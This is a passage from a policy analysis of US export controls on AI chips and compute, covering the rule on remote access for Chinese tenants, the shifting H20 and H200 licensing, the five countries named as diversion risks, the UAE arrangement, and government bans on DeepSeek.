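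| H100s rented to the tenant | Compute provided | Licence because of the tenant? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in a data centre with 10,000 | 15.8 million TPP | Yes, under section 744.24 |
| 700 in a data centre with 10,000 | 11.1 million TPP | No |
| 700 in a data centre with 1,000 | 11.1 million TPP | Yes, under section 744.23 |
| 400 in each of two linked data centres | 12.7 million TPP | Yes, under section 744.24 |
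| 400 in each of two unconnected data centres | 6.3 million TPP each | No |
| 1,000 in a data centre with 10,000, used only to recommend products | 15.8 million TPP | No, if the supplier reports it |

Data centres count as linked if they work together as one system. According to Katten, this includes digitally connected sites that share resources, balance workloads or copy data between them. The definition is a sensible precaution, since an operator could otherwise split a large cluster between two buildings and call it two small ones. It restricts a tenant less if the tenant runs separate copies of a finished model at unconnected sites, because the copies don't need to exchange much data.

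Lawyers differ in how they describe the total. WilmerHale refers to the access that restricted "companies" receive, while Katten and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) refer to access for "a" company. The wording matters to an operator with two unrelated Chinese tenants that rent 400 chips each, because it affects whether their chips are counted together. A cautious operator would count them together, and a cautious supplier would require the operator to do so.

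WilmerHale calls the threshold of 760 chips low. It is less than half of what the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule let exporters ship as a small order, and a small fraction of the clusters leading developers use. However, a Chinese company could still train a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 on rented chips without this licence. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, released in December 2024, with about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. With 757 chips, just below the threshold, that would take about five months. The resulting model would be well behind the best models of 2026.

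The new requirement also has a geographical limit. Export controls apply to chips that leave the United States or are already abroad, so section 744.24 does not stop the Shanghai group from renting 1,000 H100s in Virginia. There is some logic to this, because American authorities can inspect a data centre in Virginia and order it to cut off a customer. But WilmerHale notes that the rule has no exception for an American company that runs a data centre abroad.

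### Knowing the customer's customer

The supplier in Taiwan has to know something about the tenant to apply these tests, but suppliers have an obvious motive not to find out. BIS has tried to remove that motive. Its regulations count awareness that something is highly probable as "knowledge", as Jones Day points out. The supplier must ask whether the data centre's customers have owners or parents in China or another restricted country, and keep records of the answers. If the operator can't or won't answer, the supplier must resolve the matter before shipping, or risk being treated as though it knew of a violation.

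These checks also cover the tenant's customers. If the Johor operator rents to a Singaporean start-up that trains a model for the Shanghai group, the chips indirectly serve the Shanghai group, and the supplier may need a licence. This closes an easy way round the rule, but it also requires a hardware company to understand a contract between two other companies, neither of which has a duty to share it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators' existing contracts may not entitle them to the information they now need.

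The duty continues after delivery. If the tenant starts with 700 chips and later asks for 100 more, BIS treats the increase as a new transfer, and the operator must get a licence even though the servers stay in the same racks. When a supplier ships without a licence, it must tell the recipient in advance that a later increase could require one.

Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to keep their Chinese customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule doesn't make clear which existing arrangements qualify for this period, and advises companies to estimate how much revenue they could lose and whether services might stop. The strongest commercial objection to the rule is that an operator in an allied country may have borrowed money to build a data centre, relying on a lawful contract that it now needs the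 US government's permission to honour.

BIS has made one significant exception for business. A data centre does not need the licence if it provides the compute only for a commercial recommender system, which ranks or suggests products and content, and if the supplier reports the arrangement. The system must have no other purpose and must not generate new content. A Chinese online shop could therefore rent 1,000 H100s to decide which shoes to show its customers, but it would lose the exception if it also used them to train a chatbot.

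The Bureau of Industry and Security says that recommender systems do not pose the same threat to national security. That is reasonable if the threat is a weapon or a cyberattack. It is harder to reconcile with the 2024 law that forced the sale of TikTok, since one of Congress's worries was that China might use the app's recommendations to influence Americans. The exception also depends heavily on honest reporting, because an H100 that runs a recommender system can be switched to almost any other task the same day.

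### When the answer changes

The last step is the application. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case, but Federal Register (2026) sets a presumption of denial for a company headquartered in China that wants to buy chips for its own offices outside China. Under the written rules, the Shanghai group therefore has a better chance of renting 1,000 H100s from the Johor operator than of buying them for a nearby subsidiary.

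American policy on selling AI chips to China changed direction several times in 2025 and 2026, while China's designation stayed the same.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. The government can notify a company in this way that particular goods need a licence, even if they fall outside the published limits. It said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the company said that officials had promised to grant the licences after all, and in August President Trump said the government would receive 15% of the revenue from these sales.

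The security case against the H20 was stronger than its TPP suggests, because a threshold based on computing power did not account for memory speed. The chip is far slower than an H100 at the calculations that dominate training, but it reads data from its memory faster. Memory speed often limits how quickly a finished model can produce answers, so the H20 is useful for running models for large numbers of people.

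Nvidia replied that a ban would drive its Chinese customers to Huawei and fund Huawei's next chip. The argument has some merit, though Nvidia stood to lose billions from a ban. Neither argument changed much between April and July, but the trade negotiation with China did. Howard Lutnick, the secretary of commerce, publicly linked resuming H20 sales to China to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers badly needed. This suggests the government had come to treat the restriction partly as something to bargain with.

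BIS now has a similar power to send letters about data centres. WilmerHale explains that the November rule lets BIS tell an individual company that it needs a licence for specified goods or destinations. Officials can then respond quickly to a chip or customer that the general rule missed, but it is harder for anyone else to know the policy.

The H200 has the same computing power (TPP) as the H100, more than six times that of the H20, and its memory is faster than the H100's. According to BIS, the January 2026 move to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, falls within those limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not.

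An applicant has to meet several conditions. Pillsbury, another law firm, explains that an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each batch. A company from a D:5 country or Macau cannot control the laboratory. The Chinese buyer must secure the chips physically and screen its own customers, so that nobody without permission can use them remotely. Total shipments of a product, such as Nvidia's H200, to China and Macau must not exceed half of what the seller has shipped for use in the United States.

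The cap is based on American demand rather than any estimate of how much compute would be dangerous in Chinese hands. The allowance for H200s will stop growing as American customers move to newer chips, but it could be very large at the start. Even 10,000 H200s would provide about 158 million TPP, more than 13 times the 12 million TPP at which a foreign data centre needs a licence to rent to Chinese companies. The rules do not contradict each other, because both transactions need a licence. But it is hard to regard 12 million TPP as the point where compute becomes dangerous when officials may approve far more for delivery to China itself.

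The commercial motives were fairly open. Wilson Sonsini's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* (2026) lists three aims: giving American data centres priority in supply, encouraging domestic manufacturing, and profiting from sales to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the new review policy was accompanied by a higher tariff on chips with the same performance limits. The 25% tariff exempts many American users. Chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States for testing before they go to China, so the US government can collect the tariff.

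BIS also defended the change on security grounds, saying it was necessary to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI. Supporters could argue that it is safer for Chinese developers to rely on an older American chip than to have a strong incentive to build a better one. The conditions on testing and customer screening also give the US government some information about where the chips go. Opponents could answer that the H200 was still many times more powerful than the H20, which the same government had considered too dangerous to sell freely nine months earlier. Both sides are making predictions about Chinese industry, and China's designation does not show which is right.

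The change did not extend to Chinese companies abroad. An application to send H200s to a Chinese company in Shanghai gets case-by-case review, while an application to send them to its subsidiary in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. If the worry is what the Chinese state might do with the chips, the stricter rule should apply to Shanghai, where the state has much more power over a data centre. A possible practical defence is that the seller of a licensed shipment to China has at least told the government where the chips are going, whereas officials suspect that many orders from third countries conceal the real user.

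Welcoming the November rule, John Moolenaar also said that America's most advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The word "most" matters because chips one generation older can be sold with approval.

**Affiliates of listed companies.** Until September 2025, adding a company to the Entity List did not automatically restrict its legally separate subsidiaries. BIS then extended the restrictions to any business at least half-owned by one or more listed companies. The security case for this rule is that a listed company could otherwise buy through a new subsidiary.

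The commercial objections were also substantial. Exporters would have to trace the shareholders of thousands of businesses, some in countries with poor ownership records. China responded with much wider controls on rare earths, which factories around the world depend on. Both governments suspended their measures as part of the trade truce that followed, and the American suspension began on 10 November 2025.

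The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but shortly before then BIS extended it to 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). As of early December, the rule has not been repealed but has no effect. An exporter can for now treat an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company as a separate customer, though a contract that runs into the new year is risky because the suspension may end.

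The suspension of the affiliates rule matters less for advanced AI chips than for many other goods. Zhipu, for example, is on the Entity List, but the headquarters rule would restrict sales of H100s to its subsidiaries anyway, because their parent is in Beijing. The affiliates rule would mainly affect goods that do not need a licence for every Chinese buyer, such as less powerful processors, ordinary servers and some factory equipment. It would also affect subsidiaries of listed companies headquartered outside the D:5 countries, which the headquarters rule does not cover.

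## Countries treated as a diversion risk

Since November 2026, most companies in Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand have needed an American licence to import advanced AI chips. The US government justifies this with the diversion claim, that chips and compute pass through these countries to Chinese companies. It does not call any of the five hostile, and it has not complained about how carefully their engineers build AI. Thailand is a US treaty ally, Singapore lets American warships operate from its Changi naval base, and Washington named Brazil a "major non-NATO ally" in 2019.

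To stop diversion, BIS extended its chip controls beyond China in October 2023 to countries including the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). But BIS chose the countries by reusing groups it had drawn up for weapons controls. Singapore and Malaysia were in none of those groups, so the extended controls did not cover them while their data-centre industries grew. The Biden and Trump administrations then tried nearly opposite remedies.

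### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration published a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. "Diffusion" here means the spread of AI technology between countries. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors and to supply it to companies and countries that accepted certain safety and security measures. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule.

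The rule sorted the world into three tiers.

| Tier | Members | Limit on advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured partners | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | Almost none |
| Middle tier | About 120 countries, including Brazil, India, Israel, Malaysia, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | A national cap up to 2027, with several ways to get more |
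| Arms-embargoed countries | Country Group D:5 and Macau | Presumption of denial |

The cap for each middle-tier country was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s over three years. That is half as many as the American company xAI had put into a single cluster in Memphis by the end of 2024.

Several provisions softened the cap. A buyer could import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the national total. A government could double its country's cap by signing a security agreement with Washington. Companies could also apply for approved status, which exempted them from the cap. A local company with this status could install up to about 320,000 H100s' worth of compute in a country by the end of 2027. A company from the United States or a favoured partner could build in many countries under one approval, but it could place no more than 7% of its compute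 in any one middle-tier country and no more than a quarter in all of them together. American companies also had to keep at least half of their compute in the United States.

To win approved status, a company had to secure its buildings and networks to American government standards, vet its staff, report on its chips and reduce its dependence on suppliers from arms-embargoed countries. These conditions would have made chips harder to steal or lend out secretly, but would not have shown whether the models trained on those chips were safe.

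The best argument for a worldwide system is that smugglers and data-centre tenants can move to avoid restrictions on individual countries. If BIS restricts Malaysia, the next data centre for Chinese customers can be built in an unrestricted country, and officials have to start again. A rule that covers every country also means the US government doesn't have to accuse any particular one. The approval conditions put the burden on the company running the data centre, which knows far more about its customers than a customs service does.

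The weakness of the AI Diffusion Rule was that it presumed a risk of diversion in about 120 countries without finding one in any of them. It treated only ten of the European Union's 27 members as favoured partners, though goods move freely among all of them. Poland and Portugal are both in NATO, but they got the same cap on AI chip imports as countries with which the United States has no alliance. Two European commissioners responded that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

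American companies mostly objected to the loss of sales. Nvidia called the rule "misguided", and Microsoft argued in February 2025 that customers in the middle tier would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not count on American ones. Huawei could barely make enough AI chips for China in 2025, so Microsoft's warning applied more to later years. But a government planning a power station and a data centre has to think ten years ahead, so uncertain supply might well influence its choice.

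According to Morrison Foerster, the Trump administration dropped the rule amid these protests from industry and allies. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, leaving exporters unsure which parts still applied. The November 2026 rule removed the tiers, the caps, the approved status for data centres and a control on the trained parameters of advanced models. One licence exception survives, for companies that manufacture advanced computing equipment, according to National Law Review.

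### The five-country requirement

The new approach names particular countries instead of ranking all of them. Poland and Switzerland are clearly better off, since they now face neither a cap nor a national licence requirement. Covered shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand face a licence requirement for the first time, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

In the summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security says the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", but in a later passage it calls the risk "unacceptable". These are different tests, because a risk can be above normal and still small enough to accept, especially if the normal level is very low. The agency does not say what level it regards as normal.

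Besides the importing country's export controls, officials reviewing an application consider the effect on American national security and foreign policy, and how well the country's government coordinates with BIS on enforcement. A country that polices its own companies strictly could still do badly on the last factor if it refused to share files with American investigators. Liu Han-Wei, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told CNA that this raises expectations of the region's governments but does not formally hand them enforcement, since the duties fall on companies.

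According to A&O Shearman, applications for countries in Groups D:1 and D:4, such as Vietnam and Saudi Arabia, get a presumption of approval, unless the country is also in D:5. Applications for the five newly named countries get only case-by-case review, so a Singaporean company has, on paper, a worse starting position than a Vietnamese or Saudi one. This ranking is odd, since BIS extended the chip controls to the older groups in 2023 because of diversion, even if it had put those groups together for other reasons.

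The exemption for American-owned recipients loosens the controls, but an exporter that uses it must file a report by the first business day of each month. According to National Law Review, the report must include the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any further users, the product's name and classification, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the date.

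This exemption is sensible in that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have large compliance departments, and American prosecutors can reach their executives and their money. The separate rule on remote access still applies to them. But ownership is a crude proxy for trustworthiness. A Brazilian university has to apply for a licence, while a small American-owned operator nearby only has to be reported. The monthly reports could provide much of the same information about the university's chips, so the risk of diversion alone doesn't easily explain the different treatment.

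The exemption may change or end. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mention recent comments by President Trump about possible limits on data centres that American companies run abroad, but it is unclear whether such limits will become policy.

The listing also affects companies that design chips. If a designer or its parent company is in one of the five countries, a chip factory can no longer use some of the ways of showing that the designer's product is not a restricted data-centre chip. A Malaysian start-up designing a processor for cars could therefore face more paperwork to have its chips made in Taiwan, because other companies are suspected of sending Nvidia servers from Johor to China.

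The secretary of commerce can add more countries, but BIS has not published a score or threshold that a government could use to judge whether it is close to being added or what it would have to do to be removed. Liu thinks other countries may read this power as a signal. It might encourage them to check more carefully where chips go, although they would have to guess how much checking is enough.

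### Evidence for each country

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published one sentence explaining why it named the five countries. The sentence, quoted in Último Segundo's *EUA passam a exigir licença para venda de chips avançados ao Brasil* (2026), covers all five together and cites concerns that advanced computing equipment is being diverted without authorisation to companies and countries of concern. The official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not name any of the five.

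It would be unreasonable to expect proof to the standard of a criminal court, because governments often have intelligence they cannot publish and a licence requirement is much milder than a ban. But outsiders have to judge the listing by the public record, which varies greatly between countries.

**Singapore.** The best-known allegations concern Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company based there. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the company, which had split from a Chinese gaming business two years earlier, had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's technology. It also reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies evade export controls. Singapore's police said they were investigating too. Nvidia replied that it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no reason to think anyone had diverted its products. On 15 November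 2026, the day before BIS released the rule, Megaspeed said it conducted "legitimate and lawful business", according to CNA.

Megaspeed is accused both of sending chips to China, which was illegal without a licence, and of keeping chips in Southeast Asia and renting them to Chinese customers, which BIS's own advice had appeared to allow. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, called this renting a "shadow trade" in an interview quoted by CNA, but said it was technically legal. Counting every Chinese rental customer as a case of diversion will give a much higher figure for Singapore's companies than counting only smuggled servers.

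Singapore has also prosecuted suspected offenders. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about who would end up using the servers they bought. A minister said the servers had gone on to Malaysia. The case supports the American claim that traders use Singapore to divert goods, but it is also evidence that the government acts against those it finds.

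**Malaysia and Thailand.** In November 2025 American prosecutors charged four people with exporting Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They allege that the group bought the chips through a Florida company that called itself an estate agent but never dealt in property. According to the charges, about 400 A100s reached China, and investigators stopped later shipments of H100s and H200s. Because the alleged front company was in the United States, the case suggests that the location of a buyer's headquarters can be a poor guide to where its chips will go.

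The White House has accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia hardware and, more specifically, of training Kimi K3 on servers in Thailand. If Moonshot or a front company bought the servers without a licence, the purchase broke the headquarters rule. If a Thai operator owned them and rented out time, it is less clear whether any rule was broken, because BIS's claim that some renting was already illegal is disputed. The servers' location doesn't show which of these happened, and even a proven case would concern only one customer and one site.

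**Indonesia.** In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to a Jakarta data centre, where a Shanghai company was meant to rent them. The arrangement appeared to comply with the rules at the time. Maria Monica Wihardja, a researcher at the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, told CNA that Indonesia has no dedicated export-control system and relies on scattered customs and trade laws. Someone could therefore re-export an imported server without clear legal consequences. She says that Singapore and Malaysia have export-control laws, and that Thailand has a framework but has not fully implemented it.

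Weak export controls make diversion easier, but they are not evidence that diversion has taken place. Many countries outside the list also have weak controls, and most of them import too few AI chips to cause concern.

The number of known cases is also a poor guide to risk. Malaysia has built the most data-centre capacity in Southeast Asia, so it would probably have the most cases even if its companies were as honest as everyone else's. Prosecutions also tend to come from places where investigators are looking. A better measure would be the share of imported chips that go missing or end up with a barred user, but nobody has published that share for any of the five countries or for any others.

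The list looks incomplete if renting chips to Chinese companies counts as evidence of diversion risk. Japan is not on it, although the Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the Chinese company Tencent was using Blackwell chips in a data centre in Osaka. BIS may trust the Japanese government to enforce the new rules. That would be a good reason to leave Japan off, but listing would then depend on BIS's confidence in a government as well as on the traffic in chips.

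### Why Brazil?

Brazil is the hardest case to explain. Lucas (2026) reports in *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA de risco* that it is the only Latin American country on the list. Queiroz (2026) notes in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* that BIS identified no Brazilian company and gave no evidence of a specific diversion there, and concludes that the listing is preventive.

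There are some plausible reasons for treating Brazil as a diversion risk as a preventive measure. Brazil has plenty of renewable electricity and a tax programme, Redata, meant to attract data centres. TikTok, founded by the Chinese company ByteDance, has announced a very large data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará. China has been Brazil's main trading partner since 2009, and *Entre Washington e Pequim* (Antonelli, 2026) puts their trade at about $135.6 billion in 2021. If Chinese companies lost access to chips in Malaysia, Brazil would be a natural place to look next.

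This argument is weaker than it seems, because the headquarters rule already covers Chinese-owned companies in Ceará and the remote-access rule covers Brazilian operators with large Chinese tenants. The national listing adds a licence requirement for Brazilian companies with no Chinese owner and no Chinese customer. That requirement would be justified if BIS thought such companies often hid their real customers, but BIS has published nothing about Brazil to suggest this.

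Relations between the US and Brazilian governments have also been poor. In July 2025 Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, partly to protest the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. There is no public evidence that the dispute influenced the chip list, but the US has not stated its reasons, so Brazilians who suspect a link cannot check that suspicion against an official explanation.

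Antonelli, who directs the Brazilian institute Atlantos, takes a position between the two governments. She accepts that the American security concern is serious and that no country has to hand strategic technology to its adversaries. But she objects that the listing signals distrust and makes ordinary trade permanently dependent on political permission. Her objection is fair even if every Brazilian application succeeds, because buyers must still plan for a possible refusal.

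### Replies and early effects

Two Singaporean ministries said on 17 November that they had begun talks with the United States about trusted access to chips for companies in Singapore, CNA reports. The government has also defended its record against the old complaint that Nvidia bills far more chips to Singapore than are used there. Its explanation matches Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2025, in which the company said that customers use Singapore to centralise invoicing and that the products almost always go elsewhere.

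Malaysia began tightening its rules before it was listed. Since July 2025, exporting American AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, has required a permit from its trade ministry. In November 2026, shortly before BIS acted, the trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Power use is a helpful check because a data centre that reports thousands of chips but uses little electricity may no longer have them. These measures may still help individual applications.

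The obvious response for Thailand and Indonesia is legal reform. Experts interviewed by CNA suggested that Thailand could implement its existing framework and Indonesia could pass a dedicated law. Wihardja calls the listing "a good wake-up call" and thinks better regulation could make the region more attractive to investors. But neither government knows whether reform would get its country off the list.

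Soon after the announcement, Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips* reported that Brazil's government was considering whether to contest the restriction or negotiate. Its sources said the matter had not yet caused significant concern and that American control over the supply of these chips gave Washington great influence.

ABES, Brazil's software association, warned that the rule could raise costs, make AI investment harder and put Brazilian companies at a disadvantage to American ones, according to Lucas. The government has an interest too, because the science ministry plans to spend about R$1 billion on a supercomputer that may need thousands of advanced processors, according to Queiroz. The new rule does not mention the project, but the ministry could choose a supplier, have the money ready and still have to wait for an American licence.

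The rule has been in force for only a few weeks, so most claims about its effect on investment are predictions. Matthias Hendrichs, the adviser to AI companies, expects new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months. He told CNA that lenders will hold back money if a developer can't tell them when the chips will arrive, and that some Malaysian data-centre deals were on hold even before BIS published the rule. An empty data centre earns almost nothing, so a six-month delay can seriously damage a company that has borrowed to build one.

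Thailand and Malaysia have a lot of investment at stake. The UN's trade and development agency counted $9 billion of data-centre investment in Thailand and $4 billion in Malaysia in the first three quarters of 2025, which put both among the world's leading recipients. Malaysia may be more exposed than you would expect from its smaller total, because some of the demand for its data-centre capacity comes from China. The New Straits Times, cited by CNA, reported that Malaysian construction companies could suffer if new projects slow, but that projects by large American cloud companies are better placed.

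Ordinary users of AI should notice much less. A bank in Bangkok can still rent computing power from an American provider, and Hendrichs says that AI adoption can continue in this way. The restriction hurts local telecoms companies, research institutes and governments that want to own their chips. It therefore pushes customers towards American cloud companies, whether or not Washington intended this. Eduardo Araral, a public-policy professor at the National University of Singapore, urges countries in the region to avoid being forced to choose between the United States and China. A company that needs the best chips and also has Chinese customers may now find that choice difficult to avoid.

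### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates was once a more prominent suspect than most of the five countries. Many American officials worried about G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother. In January 2024 the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to investigate G42's links to Chinese companies, including Huawei. G42 denied wrongdoing, said it was removing Chinese equipment, and sold its Chinese investments. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a security agreement it had worked out with the American and Emirati governments.

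The relationship changed much faster under Trump. During his visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced a data-centre campus with a planned power supply of five gigawatts, about 200 times what a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws. The Emirates promised to align their security rules with American ones to prevent diversion. They also promised to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips.

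BIS wrote this new status into its regulations in July 2026, in its rule "Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates". The November rule still requires a licence for the country, but A&O Shearman report that applications get a presumption of approval. Holland & Knight add that no licence is needed when a transaction involves only certain preapproved entities. So an Emirati company on the approved list can buy chips more easily than a Singaporean one, although both countries were in the middle tier of the AI Diffusion Rule less than two years earlier.

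Part of this change is a reasonable response to evidence. G42 gave up Chinese equipment and investments and agreed to conditions that American officials could check. The Emirati industry is also concentrated in a few companies close to the state, so Washington can negotiate with a small number of people and hold them responsible. Malaysia's data centres have many owners, including foreign funds, and a promise from the Malaysian government would not bind them all equally.

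The Emirates' promises to invest in the United States, such as in a data centre in Texas, do not stop anyone from sending a server from Abu Dhabi to China. Concentrated ownership also has a drawback, because the few people in charge could help a Chinese partner on a much larger scale than a trader with a warehouse in Johor could. American officials are betting that the Emirates now has too much to lose to allow this.

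Singapore's talks about trusted access could lead to a similar arrangement, with easier terms for companies that accept inspections. Singapore has stronger institutions than most countries that might ask for such an arrangement, but it cannot offer five gigawatts of power. Thailand and Indonesia will find better treatment harder to afford than Abu Dhabi did if it requires investment in the United States.

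## Restrictions on AI models instead of chips

Chip controls limit what a country can build, but they don't stop it from offering a finished model to foreign users through a website, a phone app or a downloadable file. Since January 2025, several governments have restricted the use of Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's. In June 2026, the United States also ordered an American company to block all foreigners' access to two of its models.

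### The bans on DeepSeek

DeepSeek's app became popular around the world in the last week of January 2025, and the first restrictions came within days. Italy's data protection authority asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored that data. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The order enforced European privacy law, which a Canadian company would also have broken by giving the same answer. Italians could still run the published model on their own machines.

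South Korea's privacy regulator relied on similar law and got further. DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there in February 2025, and the regulator found that it had sent users' data abroad without their consent. The company revised its privacy policy, and the app returned in late April. The foreign, trade and defence ministries had separately blocked DeepSeek on their computers, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The revised privacy policy doesn't settle whether officials should enter information into a Chinese company's website.

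Taiwan's digital ministry told public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use DeepSeek because it was a Chinese product and could send information abroad. Taiwan has more reason than most to judge products by their country of origin, since China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. Australia's Home Affairs Department ordered DeepSeek removed from federal government systems on 4 February. The minister said the decision was about risk, not any country, though one stated risk was that a foreign government could demand the data.

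In the United States, the Pentagon's network agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also barred it from government devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. Texas, New York and Virginia restricted state employees' use of DeepSeek within weeks.

A ban across the civilian federal government took another year and a half. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) signed the order on 24 July 2026 but made it public only on 19 October. The order is based on a 2018 law about risks in the government's supply chain. Civilian agencies must remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them, unless the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, grants an exception. DHS must review the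 order every year. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek.

| Measure | Legal ground | Scope | Dates | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Data protection | Processing of Italian users' data | From January 2025 | Conduct |
| South Korea's privacy regulator | Data protection | New downloads of the app | February to April 2025 | Conduct |
| South Korean ministries | Government devices | Their own computers | From February 2025 | Data handling |
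| Taiwan | Government information security | Public bodies and critical infrastructure | From January 2025 | Nationality |
| Australia | Government security rules | Federal systems and devices | From February 2025 | Data handling and a foreign government's powers |
| Virginia | Governor's order | State devices and networks | From February 2025 | Nationality and test results |
| US Defense Department | 2026 defence act | Military systems | From December 2025 | Named developer and its owner |
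| US civilian agencies | Procurement | Purchases and IT systems | From July 2026 | Mostly nationality |

### Nationality or behaviour

The DHS order's main argument is that DeepSeek keeps data on servers in China, where the law gives the government wide powers to obtain it. This is the adversary claim applied to software, and no improvement to the model could address it. The order also cites DeepSeek's collection of personal information when people sign up and the possibility that it tracks their devices. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that some of these concerns could apply to American AI products too.

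The order does cite some testing by outside researchers, who found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). But those vulnerabilities are in the app, not the model, and the company could fix them with an update. DHS also warned that the models could generate inaccurate, biased or harmful content, which is true of every language model on the market.

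Virginia's order comes closer to a safety claim. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* says the order drew on studies that found unencrypted data transmission, vulnerability to jailbreaking and a failure to block harmful prompts. Unencrypted transmission is a good reason to keep an app off state employees' laptops. Weak refusals make less sense as a reason for a ban that covers only those employees, since they are not the people most likely to ask for malware.

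Several American proposals would drop the testing. In June 2025 members of both parties, including John Moolenaar, introduced the No Adversarial AI Act. It would require the government to publish a list of AI products developed by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and would generally bar federal agencies from buying or using them. Agencies could make exceptions for purposes such as research and testing. A company could get off the list by showing that it was not under an adversary's control, but not by showing that its model was safe.

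The general ban had evidently not become law by November 2026, when Moolenaar and the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee were still asking for one. They want the government to extend its restrictions beyond DeepSeek to all Chinese-developed models in federal systems and contract work. Yeni Şafak reports that they also want to remove these models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on them.

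Congress has been more willing to restrict companies by name. The 2026 defence act bars the Pentagon from using models made by DeepSeek or its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer. A separate Senate bill, described in Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, covers the DeepSeek app and any successor from High-Flyer or a company it owns, so renaming the app would not avoid the ban. According to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), legislators in Georgia and Kansas preferred wording in early 2025 that also covered other Chinese models on state devices.

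The DHS order names only DeepSeek, so it doesn't stop a federal agency from using Moonshot's Kimi or Alibaba's Qwen, whose makers are subject to the same Chinese laws. A ban on all Chinese models is more consistent if the concern is what Beijing can compel companies to do. For concerns about how a model behaves, nationality is no better a test here than it is on the official lists.

### When anyone can download the model

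DeepSeek's own app sends every prompt to the company. If a user rents the same model from an American cloud provider, the prompts go to that provider, and if the user runs a downloaded copy on an isolated computer, they stay on that computer. The argument about Chinese servers therefore supports a ban on DeepSeek's service much better than a ban on its model.

The DHS order covers both, and it extends to products that other companies have developed using "DeepSeek implementations", wherever they run. According to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), a note for government suppliers, many contractors must make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors supplied or used such a product. They must report any they find within three business days.

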